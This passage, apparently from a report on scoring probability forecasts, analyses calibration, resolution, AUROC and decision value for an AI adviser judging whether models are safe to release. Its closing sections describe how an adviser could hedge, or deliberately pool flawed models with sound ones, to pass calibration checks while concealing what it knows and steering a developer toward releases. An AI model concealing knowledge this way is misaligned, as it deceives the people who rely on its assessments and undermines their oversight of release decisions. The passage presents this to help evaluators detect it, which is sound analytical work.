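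Grouping similar forecasts reduces the problem, but the result then depends on the groups, as it does for expected calibration error. Siegert tried two methods on 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the last one. Recalibration with five bins lowered the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.116, while a smooth curve lowered it only to 0.128, so the same forecasts appeared worse calibrated but higher in resolution with the bins than with the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by hand. Their method merges neighbouring forecasts wherever the higher forecast has a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

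*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a sample decomposition overestimates how much recalibration could improve a forecaster's score. The observed frequencies partly reflect chance, so a correction fitted to them will do less well on new cases. With only a few past release reviews, an adviser's measured resolution could be mostly noise.

### Why sharpness and resolution coincide under calibration

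For a calibrated adviser, the stated probability p equals the frequency f in every group. The average of p(1 − p) is then also the average of f(1 − f), which is the Brier score after recalibration, or uncertainty minus resolution. Therefore

average p(1 − p) = b(1 − b) − resolution.

For the sorting adviser, this is 0.0644 = 0.09 − 0.0256. Among calibrated advisers who assess the same cases, the one with sharper forecasts by this measure also has higher resolution and a better Brier score. The equation fails without calibration. The hedging adviser's average is 0.0909, not the 0.0644 the equation gives for its resolution, and the coin-flipping adviser's is 0, not 0.09.

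*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) argues that resolution is a more general notion than sharpness. Alexander Tsyplakov proved the sharpness principle in 2011, after showing that it requires forecasts to match the outcomes among cases with the same forecast. (For yes/no questions, this is the definition of calibration used here.) But he doubted the principle's practical use, because real forecasts are rarely calibrated exactly. Pohle replaces it with the aim of both minimising calibration error and maximising resolution. This applies to any forecast, calibrated or not, including forecasts of a single number such as next year's inflation.

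The change matters when more information brings a risk of more error. In Pohle's example, a forecaster predicts the sum of two independent random parts, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but can observe only one of them. Always forecasting the long-run average of 0 gives a mean squared error of 2, and observing one part exactly reduces it to 1. If the forecaster observes that part through a noisy instrument and uses the reading as the forecast, the mean squared error is 1 plus the variance of the noise. With a noise variance of 0.5, the error is 1.5, which is still better than ignoring the instrument, even though the forecast is miscalibrated. With a noise variance of 2, the error is 3, which is worse than ignoring it, although the readings contain information and a forecaster who discounted them properly would do better than always forecasting 0. An AI adviser that draws on a new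 and noisy safety test faces the same choice, and a rule that considers only perfectly calibrated forecasts cannot guide it.

Sharpness is still useful in practice when forecasts assign probabilities to a range of possible values, because evaluators can measure it directly from the forecasts, whereas estimating resolution takes a great deal of data. This advantage is small when the forecast is a single probability of a flaw.

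### Solar flares and football

Two sets of solar flare forecasts were almost equally well calibrated but differed greatly in quality. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts for 577 days in 2016 and 2017, with flares of the chosen size on 30.3% of the days. The calibration error was 0.006 for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and 0.007 for the Korean agency. The American forecasts had a resolution of 0.073, about twice the Korean forecasts' 0.035. The Brier score was 0.144 for the American forecasts and 0.184 for the Korean ones, compared with 0.211 for the best constant forecast.

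The Dublin forecasts had a worse Brier score than the Korean ones, at 0.193, because their calibration error was much larger, at 0.034. Their resolution was higher, at 0.052, so recalibrating both sets would give the Dublin forecasts the better score, about 0.16 against 0.18. Someone choosing between two AI advisers with long records might likewise do better to take the one with the worse score and recalibrate it.

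In football, a less well calibrated forecaster can score better than a better calibrated one, even without recalibration. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, compared a statistical model based on past goals with the betting market's final odds for 2,660 matches in Italy's top league. He measured calibration for home wins by a slope, which is 1 when the probabilities can be taken at face value and above 1 when they are too cautious. The model's slope was 0.995 and the market's was 1.103, so the market's probabilities were slightly too cautious. Their expected calibration errors were nearly the same. But the market's forecasts were sharper, and they did better on the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score but designed for ordered outcomes (home win, draw, away win). Lower is better on this score, and the market got 0.1905 against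 the model's 0.1972. The market was ahead in all seven seasons.

Pitcan also looked for the best weighted combination of the two forecasts and found that it gave the model zero weight. Part of the market's advantage came from late team news that the model didn't have. A third forecaster, which used only the historical frequency of each result, had the lowest expected calibration error for home wins and away wins, but its score of 0.2318 was far worse than the others'.

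### Discrimination and AUROC

Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the hit rate (the share of flawed models that trigger an alarm) against the false alarm rate (the share of sound models that do) as the alarm threshold moves from high to low. If any forecast above 10% triggers an alarm, the sorting adviser has a hit rate of 84% (84 of 100) and a false alarm rate of about 13% (116 of 900).

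The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed model has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen sound one, counting a tie as half. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The sorting adviser ranks 84 × 784 = 65,856 of them correctly and 16 × 116 = 1,856 incorrectly, and the other 22,288 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore (65,856 + 11,144)/90,000, or 0.856. The constant adviser ties on every pair and gets 0.5, as does the coin-flipping adviser on average.

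The hedging adviser's AUROC is also 0.856, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Replacing 8% with 2% and 20% with 42% leaves every flawed model above, below or level with the same sound models as before. The same is true of any strictly increasing recalibration, which keeps higher forecasts higher. A recalibration that merges two different forecasts into one creates new ties and can change AUROC. For example, merging the sorting adviser's two groups lowers AUROC from 0.856 to 0.5.

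AUROC depends on the direction of the ranking, but Murphy's resolution doesn't. Suppose an adviser sorts the models correctly but swaps the probabilities, stating 42% for the 800 safer models and 2% for the 200 riskier ones. Its resolution is still 0.0256, because the two groups have very different frequencies of flaws. Its AUROC is only 0.144, and its calibration error of 0.16 gives it a Brier score of 0.224. Anyone with the adviser's record could turn it into the sorting adviser by swapping the probabilities back, but a developer without that record would be badly misled.

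A high AUROC can also be less useful than it looks when flaws are rare. The hit rate and false alarm rate don't depend on the base rate, so the sorting adviser's AUROC would stay the same if only 10 of the 1,000 models had a flaw. But it would flag about 8 flawed models and 128 sound ones, so a flagged model would have only a 6% chance of having a flaw. Citing the statistician David Hand, Dimitriadis and colleagues give another reason not to use AUROC as an overall measure. AUROC implicitly weights decision thresholds in a way that depends on the forecasts themselves, when the weights should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. They prefer the resolution part of the Brier score, which AUROC tracked closely in their solar flare data.

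### Better-informed advisers

All these measures depend on a choice of score. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) compares how well informed advisers are whatever the score, using the concept of sufficiency, which he takes from the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. Adviser A is sufficient for adviser B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could use them, with random draws if necessary, to produce forecasts that have the same statistical relation to the outcomes as B's. The sorting adviser is sufficient for the constant adviser, since anyone can ignore the sorting adviser's forecasts and state 10%. The sorting and hedging advisers are sufficient for each other, because each one's forecasts reveal the other's.

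Bröcker proves that if adviser A is sufficient for adviser B, A has at least as much resolution as B under every strictly proper score. (Murphy's decomposition extends to all such scores, with different formulas for the parts.) Resolution is therefore consistent with sufficiency, which defines being better informed without reference to scores. The better-informed adviser can still have a worse total score, because it may be badly calibrated. For example, the adviser with swapped labels is sufficient for the constant adviser but has a much worse Brier score.

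Often neither adviser is sufficient for the other. Suppose a calibrated adviser relies only on the earlier test that catches half of the flaws, stating 100% for the 50 models that fail and 5.3% for the 950 that pass. Nobody could reproduce its 50 certain alarms from the sorting adviser's forecasts. Nobody could use the test to match the sorting adviser's 84 hits at 116 false alarms either, because flagging more models at random until there were 116 false alarms would raise the hits to only about 56.

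Which adviser ranks higher depends on the measure. The adviser that uses the test has a resolution of 0.0426 and a Brier score of 0.0474, both better than the sorting adviser's 0.0256 and 0.0644. Its AUROC is worse, at 0.75 against 0.856. For the developer in the example, the adviser with the better Brier score is the less useful one, because even its forecast of 5.3% calls for a pause, so its advice changes no decisions.

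## When a forecast is informative enough to change a decision

A developer who must either pause or release a model uses a forecast only to tell whether the risk is above or below the decision threshold. An adviser's decision value is how much acting on its forecasts lowers the total loss, compared with the best the developer could do knowing only the base rate. In the worked example, the 10% base rate is above the 5% threshold, so a developer without an adviser pauses all 1,000 releases and loses 1,000 units. Releasing everything would lose 2,000. An adviser that identified every flaw would reduce the loss to 100 units, one for each flawed model paused, so no adviser can have a decision value above 900 units.

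The constant adviser is worth nothing, because the developer pauses everything with or without it. With the sorting adviser, the developer releases the 800 models rated 2% and pauses the 200 rated 42%. The 16 flawed releases lose 320 units and the pauses lose 200. The total loss of 520 is 480 less than the loss from pausing everything, so the sorting adviser is worth 480 units.

The releases alone give the same figure. Each release avoids the 1-unit loss from a pause but causes an average loss of 20f units, where f is the fraction of models in the group that have a flaw. The sorting adviser therefore saves 800 × (1 − 20 × 0.02) = 480 units. Advice is decisive if its forecasts fall on the correct side of the threshold often enough, and far enough from it, to improve the choice. If 4.9% of those 800 models had a flaw instead of 2%, releasing them would still be right but would save only 16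 units.

### When miscalibration does harm

A developer who acts on the hedging adviser's forecasts as stated pauses everything and loses 1,000 units. The adviser's information is worth 480 units, but the developer gets none of that value until somebody recalibrates the forecasts to 2% and 42%.

An overconfident adviser can be worse than no adviser. Suppose an adviser gives each of 800 models a 1% chance of having a flaw, when 8% of them (64) have one, and gives each of the other 200 an 18% chance, which matches the actual rate (36). The developer releases the 800 and pauses the 200, losing 1,280 units on the flawed releases and 200 on the pauses, or 1,480 in total.

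| Adviser | Stated probabilities | Observed frequencies | Loss at face value | Loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sorting | 2%, 42% | 2%, 42% | 520 | 520 |
| Hedging | 8%, 20% | 2%, 42% | 1,000 | 520 |
| Overconfident | 1%, 18% | 8%, 18% | 1,480 | 1,000 |

The developer loses 480 units to miscalibration with either the hedging or the overconfident adviser, but only the overconfident one leaves the developer worse off than having no adviser. Expected calibration error would not have revealed this, because it is lower for the overconfident adviser (0.056) than for the hedging one (0.092).

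Recalibrating the overconfident adviser stops the harm but adds no value, because the developer would pause at either 8% or 18%. A developer who takes advice at face value gains from it only if the forecasts sort the models into groups on opposite sides of the threshold and the stated probabilities place each group on the correct side.

The harm also depends on the threshold. If a pause meant a loss of 2 units, the threshold would be 10%, and following the overconfident adviser would lose 1,680 units, compared with 2,000 for either pausing everything or releasing everything. The adviser's 1% forecast would still be far too low for a group with a true frequency of 8%, but releasing would now be the right decision because 8% is below the threshold.

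Doctors face the same problem with models that predict a patient's risk. Decision curve analysis computes how much good such a model does across the thresholds a doctor might reasonably use, and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning models for cardiac surgery, reports that few studies in that field include this analysis. One large comparison that did include it found that machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers appendicitis in children, warns that a badly calibrated model can do harm even when its discrimination looks excellent. For example, if the sorting adviser stated 0.4% and 4% for its two groups, its AUROC would still be 0.856, but the developer would release all 1,000 models and lose 2,000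 units.

### Higher resolution, lower value

Resolution can point to the wrong adviser even when both are perfectly calibrated. Adviser D states 8% for 950 models and 48% for 50. Adviser E states 1% for 400 models and 16% for 600. Both sets of forecasts add up to 100 flaws, and both advisers are right about the frequency in each group. D's resolution is

0.95 × (0.08 − 0.10)² + 0.05 × (0.48 − 0.10)² = 0.0076,

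and E's is

0.4 × (0.01 − 0.10)² + 0.6 × (0.16 − 0.10)² = 0.0054.

D therefore has the better Brier score, 0.0824 against 0.0846. But D doesn't help the developer, who pauses whether the forecast is 8% or 48% and loses 1,000 units. With E, the developer releases 400 models and loses 680 units, 80 on the 4 flawed ones and 600 on the pauses.

Almost all of D's resolution comes from the 50 models at 48%, which are far from the base rate. A developer who already pauses at 10% would also pause at 48%, so those forecasts don't change the decision. E's 400 safer models are only 9 percentage points below the base rate, but that is enough to put them below the developer's threshold for pausing.

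The order of D and E reverses at a threshold of 30%, which applies if the loss from a flawed release stays at 20 units and the loss from a pause rises to 6. The developer's default is now to release everything and lose 2,000 units. None of E's forecasts is above 30%, so E changes no decision. D's 48% forecast leads the developer to pause 50 models, for a loss of 300 units. The other 950 models include 76 flawed ones, which add a loss of 1,520, for a total of 1,820.

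The table gives the total loss at four thresholds, with a flawed release always costing 20 units.

| Threshold (cost of a pause) | No adviser | Sorting | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (0.4) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| 5% (1) | 1,000 | 520 | 1,000 | 680 |
| 30% (6) | 2,000 | 1,520 | 1,820 | 2,000 |
| 45% (9) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,970 | 2,000 |

Each of the three advisers is the best choice at some threshold. The sorting adviser has more than three times the resolution of either D or E, but it never states a probability below 2%, so it is useless at a 2% threshold, where E is still useful. At a threshold of 0.1%, which might suit a catastrophic risk, all three would be useless.

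### Blackwell's order

One adviser is sometimes better than another at every threshold. David Blackwell worked out when this happens for statistical experiments in general. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he defined one experiment as more informative than another if a decision maker who uses it can do at least as well in every decision problem, whatever the losses. Sufficiency, the concept that Bröcker applies to forecasts, implies this, because anyone who can imitate the second experiment from the first one's results can match every decision based on the second. Blackwell proved the converse for two possible states of the world, such as flawed and sound, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) proved it for any finite number of states.

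*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) uses this work to rank calibrated forecasters. A forecaster who always states the base rate ranks lowest, and one who is always certain and always right ranks highest. Between them, one forecaster ranks above another if the lower one's forecasts are averages of the higher one's.

The sorting adviser, for instance, ranks above the overconfident adviser once someone has recalibrated the latter's forecasts to 8% and 18%. Suppose someone randomly picks 680 of the sorting adviser's 800 safer models and 120 of its 200 riskier ones. On average, 13.6 + 50.4 = 64 of these 800 models are flawed, or 8%. Of the 200 models left over, 2.4 + 33.6 = 36 are flawed, or 18%. Anyone with the sorting adviser's forecasts can therefore regroup the models this way to produce forecasts exactly as good as the recalibrated ones, so nobody should prefer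 the recalibrated ones for any decision.

A simple test shows whether two calibrated advisers are comparable. Let a flawed release lose 1 unit and a pause cost t units, so that the threshold is t. Compared with pausing everything, releasing a model with probability p saves t − p on average, and the developer does this only when p is below t. The average saving per model is

S(t) = average of max(t − p, 0).

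Adviser A is at least as informative as adviser B if and only if A's S(t) is at least as large as B's for every t between 0 and 1. Blackwell, like DeGroot and Fienberg, states the test in terms of areas under cumulative distribution functions, which give the same quantity. At a threshold of 5%, S is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for E and zero for D. At 30%, it is 0.200 for E and 0.209 for D. E's S is larger from 1% to about 13%, where the curves cross, and D's is larger from there to 48%.

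D and E are therefore not comparable in Blackwell's order, which is partial and leaves a pair unranked when the better choice depends on the losses. A single number such as resolution ranks every pair, but only by letting better results at some thresholds outweigh worse results at others.

A developer also can't avoid choosing between the two advisers by picking one of their forecasts at random. DeGroot and Fienberg show that a random mixture of two calibrated forecasters is calibrated but never more informative than both. Using the two forecasts together can lead to better decisions. In the weather example of Guo and colleagues, two forecasters' overlapping reports reveal 30 dry days. Someone who prepares for rain whenever it is more likely than not makes the wrong choice on 20 of the 90 days using both forecasters, compared with 30 using either one alone.

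### Scores as averages over thresholds

Proper scores combine the losses at all thresholds in a precise way. Let a decision maker with threshold t act (here, pause) when the forecast p is at or above t. The elementary loss compares the decision with the one that hindsight would recommend:

L_t(p, y) = 1 − t if the model is flawed (y = 1) and p < t,
L_t(p, y) = t if the model is sound (y = 0) and p ≥ t,

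and zero otherwise. At a threshold of 5% these losses are 0.95 and 0.05. Multiplied by 20, they become the 19 units by which a flawed release is worse than a pause and the 1 unit that a needless pause costs.

Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes/no events is a weighted average or sum of these elementary losses:

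score(p, y) = ∫₀¹ w(t) L_t(p, y) dt,

where w(t) is never negative. Conversely, any such choice of weights gives a proper score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version of the result to work by Emir Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

The Brier score has the constant weight w(t) = 2. If the model is flawed, the forecast p leads to a mistake at every threshold above p, and the integral is

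2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)².

If the model is sound, the mistakes occur at every threshold up to p, and the integral is

2 ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p².

These are the two squared errors in the Brier score. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the same calculation gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the logarithmic score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the logarithmic case numerically by simulating bets on combined forecasts. For one method of combining forecasts, the weighted area between the method's losses and those of the best possible forecasts was 0.0891 bits per round, the same as the shortfall measured directly from the bets.

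Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average elementary loss against the threshold instead of reporting only the total. They call the plot a Murphy curve and scale it so that the area under it is the Brier score. If one adviser's curve is below another's at every threshold, that adviser is better for every decision maker and under every proper score. The American solar flare forecasts had a lower curve than the Korean ones at every threshold, so a user could have chosen between them without deciding how bad a missed flare is relative to a false alarm. For D and E, the curves would cross at 13%. E's advantage is larger at its peak but covers only 12 percentage points of thresholds, while D's smaller advantage covers 35. D has the better Brier score because the score adds up the differences across all thresholds.

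For a given threshold and outcome, the elementary loss depends only on whether the forecast is above the threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate a proper score from yes/no answers alone. An evaluator picks a threshold, asks whether the forecast is above it, and computes the loss once the outcome is known. With suitably chosen thresholds, the average loss over many cases is an unbiased estimate of the full score, though it is noisier than a score computed from the forecasts themselves. A developer could use this method even if an AI adviser would only say whether the risk was above or below a given level.

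### Low thresholds and rare events

The Brier score is a poor guide when the relevant thresholds are very low, as they are for catastrophic risks. Thresholds below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range, and the elementary loss from a needless pause at those thresholds is itself less than 0.01. The constant adviser, which leads to a pause at any threshold below 10%, has an average elementary loss of 0.9t there. Thresholds below 1% therefore contribute

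2 ∫₀^0.01 0.9t dt = 0.00009

to its Brier score of 0.09, or one part in a thousand. Perfect decisions at all of those thresholds would account for an improvement of no more than that. Under the logarithmic score the same thresholds contribute about 0.009 of 0.325, or nearly 3%, which is a larger share but still a small one.

Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.25 on the coin tosses and 0.0475 on the rare events. One who predicts every rare event perfectly but states the base rate for the coin tosses scores 0.125 overall. Another who states the base rate for the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1 overall and appears to be much better.

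Someone with a low threshold would get no benefit from the forecaster with the better score. Suppose that failing to prepare for any of these events is 100 times as bad as taking a precaution, so the threshold is 1%. A calibrated forecaster could score 0.15 on the coin tosses by stating about 18% for half of them and 82% for the rest. Every forecast, including the 5% for rare events, is above 1%, so the user takes 100 precautions, as they would without a forecaster. With the forecaster who is perfect on rare events, the user can skip precautions for the rare events that won't happen, and takes 52.5 precautions on average.

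One remedy is to change the weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns AI agents that predict whether they will complete a task, considers weights proportional to

t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score, and letting both go to 0 gives the logarithmic score. The paper also tests α = 2 and β = 4, which moves weight towards lower thresholds to penalise agents that are too confident of success. These values would be a bad choice for rare catastrophes, because the weight falls to zero as the threshold t approaches zero. Only about 2% of the weight is below a threshold of 5%, compared with 5% for the Brier score. An evaluator concerned with such risks would need α below 1. With a weight of 1/t, for example, the penalty for a forecast of p is p if the model is sound and p − 1 − ln p if it is flawed. This score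 is proper, and its penalty has no upper limit for a mistaken forecast near 0% but never exceeds 1 for a mistaken forecast near 100%.

Another remedy is to leave out the thresholds that nobody would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues derive a clipped Brier score that covers only a chosen range of thresholds in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). They show how it relates to decision curve analysis, whose supporters had criticised the ordinary Brier score as a measure of clinical usefulness. A clipped score limited to thresholds between 1% and 10% would rank E above D. They also reviewed papers at three machine learning conferences and found that most evaluations used a single fixed threshold or counted successes among the top-ranked cases. A fixed threshold is reasonable if everyone agrees on the losses, but people who disagree about how bad a flawed release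 would be need results for a range of thresholds.

### Guarantees for an unknown threshold

An adviser may not know the losses of the people it advises, or may advise many people with different losses. Forecasts that beat the base rate on one proper score may then still lead some of these people to worse decisions than the base rate would. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, describe a forecaster who predicts 100 events, half of which happen. It always states 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, so its Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Consider a user who gains 0.9 by betting on an event that happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against the event reverses these gains and losses, so the user should bet on any event with a probability above 10%. Always betting that the event will happen earns 45 − 5 = 40 units. Following the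 forecaster earns only 30, because the user loses 0.9 on each of the 10 events that the forecaster wrongly rules out.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper score, some forecasts score as well as the base rate but leave some user substantially worse off than the base rate would.

They therefore propose the U-calibration error, which is the largest loss that any user with bounded payoffs would suffer by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. For yes/no events, it is nearly enough to check a standard set of two-action choices, one for each threshold, because the worst loss over all decisions is at most twice the worst loss over that set.

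The hedging adviser has a U-calibration error of zero. A developer who follows it pauses everything at thresholds up to 8% and releases everything at thresholds above 20%, which are the right actions for a base rate of 10%. Between those thresholds, the adviser separates the two groups and lowers the loss. The overconfident adviser does harm at every threshold between 1% and 8%, and the most harm just above 1%. If a pause loses a little over 0.2 units and a flawed release loses 20, the developer loses about 1,320 units by following the overconfident adviser and about 200 by pausing everything.

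Low calibration error limits the harm from acting on forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, acting on the forecasts instead of the base rate increases the average loss by at most four times the expected calibration error. The condition on payoffs matters greatly for safety decisions, because one outcome may be a thousand times as bad as a pause. The loss from a pause is then at most 0.001 on this scale, and a calibration error that looks small can be larger than that. Suppose a pause means a loss of 1 unit and a flawed release a loss of 1,000. An adviser states a 0.05% chance of a flaw for a group of models of which 0.2% are flawed. The error is only 0.15 percentage points, but the forecast favors release. Releasing these models loses 2 units each on average, twice as much as pausing them.

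U-calibration doesn't detect the hedging adviser's fault, which is wasting information. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) compare an adviser's forecasts with recalibrated versions of the same forecasts instead of with the base rate. For a given decision, they compute how much the user would gain by replacing each stated probability with the frequency at which the event occurred when the adviser gave that probability. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

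Miscalibration does no harm in a particular decision if every forecast stays on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. Hu and Wu's example is a forecaster who states 40% when the frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but a user with a threshold of 50% loses nothing. The hedging adviser's forecasts increase the developer's losses by 480 units at a threshold of 5%. They add no losses at 10%, because 2% and 8% are both too low for a pause and 20% and 42% are both high enough.

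Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error. For the hedging adviser, the loss could therefore be anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.184. Hu and Wu also give a randomised forecasting procedure that requires no knowledge of the subject. Its expected calibration decision loss over T forecasts shrinks roughly as fast as 1/√T against any sequence of outcomes, a rate that no procedure can guarantee for expected calibration error.

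Measuring the loss from a finite record is harder. Gopalan and colleagues show that no fixed number of cases is enough in general, because the definition allows any correction of the forecasts, however erratic. The problem becomes manageable if corrections may make forecasts equal but not reverse their order. They also prove that the standard method of merging neighbouring forecasts until the frequencies rise with the forecasts does almost as well as the best correction of this kind, for every proper score at once. A developer can therefore recalibrate an adviser before deciding how bad a flawed release would be. The method would not correct an adviser that had swapped its high and low labels, because that requires reversing the order.

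### The informativeness gap

The constant adviser has a U-calibration error of zero and a calibration decision loss of zero, so neither measure can identify the more useful of two advisers. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, extend the same approach to any pair of forecasters, calibrated or not. The informativeness gap of forecaster A over forecaster B is

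gap(A, B) = maximum over decisions of [payoff from following A − payoff from following B],

where the user takes both sets of forecasts at face value. To keep the maximum finite, the definition includes only decisions in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. If A always states the base rate, the gap becomes a form of U-calibration error for B. If A is the recalibrated version of B, it becomes a form of calibration decision loss.

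In one of their examples, a slightly miscalibrated forecaster is better than a perfectly calibrated one for every decision. It rains half the time, and the calibrated forecaster always states 50%. Over 20,000 days, the other forecaster states 100% on 9,900 wet days and 0% on 9,900 dry days. It states 49% on another 100 days, of which 51 are wet, and 51% on the last 100, of which 49 are wet. It is miscalibrated because these last two forecasts are the wrong way round. But the mistake can only hurt users with a threshold very close to 50%, and they lose far less from it than they gain from knowing the weather on the other 19,800 days.

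The gap depends on which forecaster is compared with which, and it can be positive both ways. For calibrated forecasters, it is twice the largest difference between their S(t) curves from Blackwell's test. E's gap over D is 0.056, at a threshold of 8%, and D's gap over E is 0.032, at 16%. If a flawed release counts as a loss of 20 units, choosing the better adviser at these thresholds reduces losses by 560 and 320 units respectively over 1,000 reviews. Blackwell's order does not rank D and E, but the two gaps measure how much a developer could lose by choosing the wrong one. Among calibrated forecasters, A is at least as informative as B in Blackwell's sense exactly when B's gap over A is zero.

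Any measure of how useful forecasts are when taken at face value has to be sensitive to tiny changes in them. Suppose an adviser states 5.001% for every flawed model and 4.999% for every sound one. Its forecasts are almost constant and its Brier score of 0.0925 is worse than the constant adviser's, but a developer with a 5% threshold makes no mistakes and loses only 100 units. If the adviser swapped the two numbers, the developer would release all 100 flawed models, pause the 900 sound ones and lose 2,900 units. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that no measure can both reliably detect which forecaster is more useful and change smoothly with the forecasts.

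Because the gap is a maximum over all decisions, it is most useful to someone who supplies forecasts to many people, such as a company choosing which AI model to offer as an adviser. Feng and colleagues use the gap to compare language models. A developer who knows the losses from a pause and a flawed release can compute the decision value directly. At the 5% threshold, that value is 320 units for E and zero for D, regardless of their gaps at 8% and 16%.

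## Hedging, ignorance and forced confidence

An adviser might state a probability near the 10% base rate for any of four reasons. It may know nothing that sets the model apart from the other 999. It may have examined the model closely and found that the available evidence can't settle whether it has a flaw. Its training may have rewarded caution, so it states about 10% when its evidence supports 2%. Or it may know that the model has a flaw and be concealing what it knows.

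The right response to a hedged answer depends on why the adviser hedged. If the adviser lacks information, the developer needs to supply more. If the question is still open, the developer needs a better test. The developer can correct an overcautious adviser's estimates, but should not rely on an adviser that conceals what it knows.

### What recalibration can recover

Recalibration works well when an adviser shrinks all its estimates by the same rule. Platt scaling, a common method, starts from the log odds of a forecast, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50%. It replaces them with

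a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

and converts the result back to a probability. If a is above 1 and b is zero, every forecast moves away from 50%.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs a language model ten times on each forecasting question and averages the answers. The averaged forecasts clustered away from 0% and 100%, perhaps partly because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the rest. Changing the prompt did little to fix this. Platt scaling with a = √3, fixed in advance, moved the forecasts further from 50% and improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions. The best value of a for the combined forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was almost the same, at 1.72.

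This correction turns 70% into 81%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.035, but if it doesn't, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.66. The correction therefore helps only if the adviser was too cautious, and a later model may not be. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.68% worse.

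Moving forecasts away from 50% is also the wrong correction for an adviser that hedges towards a low base rate. With a = √3, the hedging adviser's 8% becomes 1.4%, which is about right, but its 20% becomes 8.3%, further from the true frequency of 42%. Its Brier score rises from 0.077 to 0.087. The developer's decisions would still improve, but only because the new numbers happen to fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. Setting a to 3.38 and b to 4.36 recovers the true frequencies of 2% and 42%, but nobody could find those values without a record of the adviser's forecasts and their outcomes.

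Correcting an adviser's calibration can still leave its confidence uninformative. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small models multiple-choice questions and how confident they were in each answer. Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions, regardless of its accuracy. One model, Gemma3-1B, answered only 25.5% of the science questions correctly, and its expected calibration error was 0.687. Platt scaling cut the error to 0.030. But the model's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.516, barely better than chance, so the corrected model was close to a constant adviser, which gives the same confidence for every answer.

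Recalibration also fails when an adviser hedges on only some cases. Suppose the sorting adviser gives half of its 200 riskier models the same number as its 800 safer ones. The larger group then contains 900 models, and 58 of them, or 6.4%, have a flaw. The developer would pause all 900 even after recalibration, so the advice has no value, although the adviser still correctly singles out 100 models with a 42% chance of a flaw.

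### Concealment by pooling

An adviser that deliberately merges cases can choose which ones to merge for its own benefit. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who knows the true probabilities and cares what the decision maker does. The decision maker follows the forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test. They prove that, in the long run, the expert can pass if and only if its forecasts are averages of the truthful ones. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the expert does best by choosing the averages that benefit it most.

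In one example, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site for longer. For some values of these two benefits, the platform does best by announcing either 15% or 85%. To stay calibrated, it swaps the two numbers on a random one in nine days, announcing 85% when the chance is 5% and 15% when the chance is 95%. On the days it announces 15%, the average chance of a good market is then 8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%.

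The same method would work in the release reviews. Suppose an adviser knows exactly which 100 models are flawed but wants as many releases as possible. It can group 47 flawed models with the 900 sound ones, state a 5% chance of a flaw (4.96% before rounding) for all 947, and state 100% for the other 53. The developer releases the 947 and loses 993 units in total, compared with 1,000 for pausing everything and 100 for acting on what the adviser knows. This adviser has a better Brier score than the sorting adviser (0.045 against 0.064), but its advice saves only 7 units relative to pausing everything, while the sorting adviser's saves 480.

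An adviser could get every model paused more easily, by stating the base rate each time, because 10% is already above the threshold.

A developer who ignored calibration and learned from results instead would still face the problem. Jain and Perchet consider decision makers who gradually drop actions that have done much worse than others. The informed expert gains at least as much against them as against the calibration test, and sometimes more.

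### Testing how an adviser behaves

An evaluator can't tell from a record of forecasts and outcomes whether an AI is concealing information or lacks it. The evaluator can learn more by varying the evidence or the questions and observing how the forecast changes.

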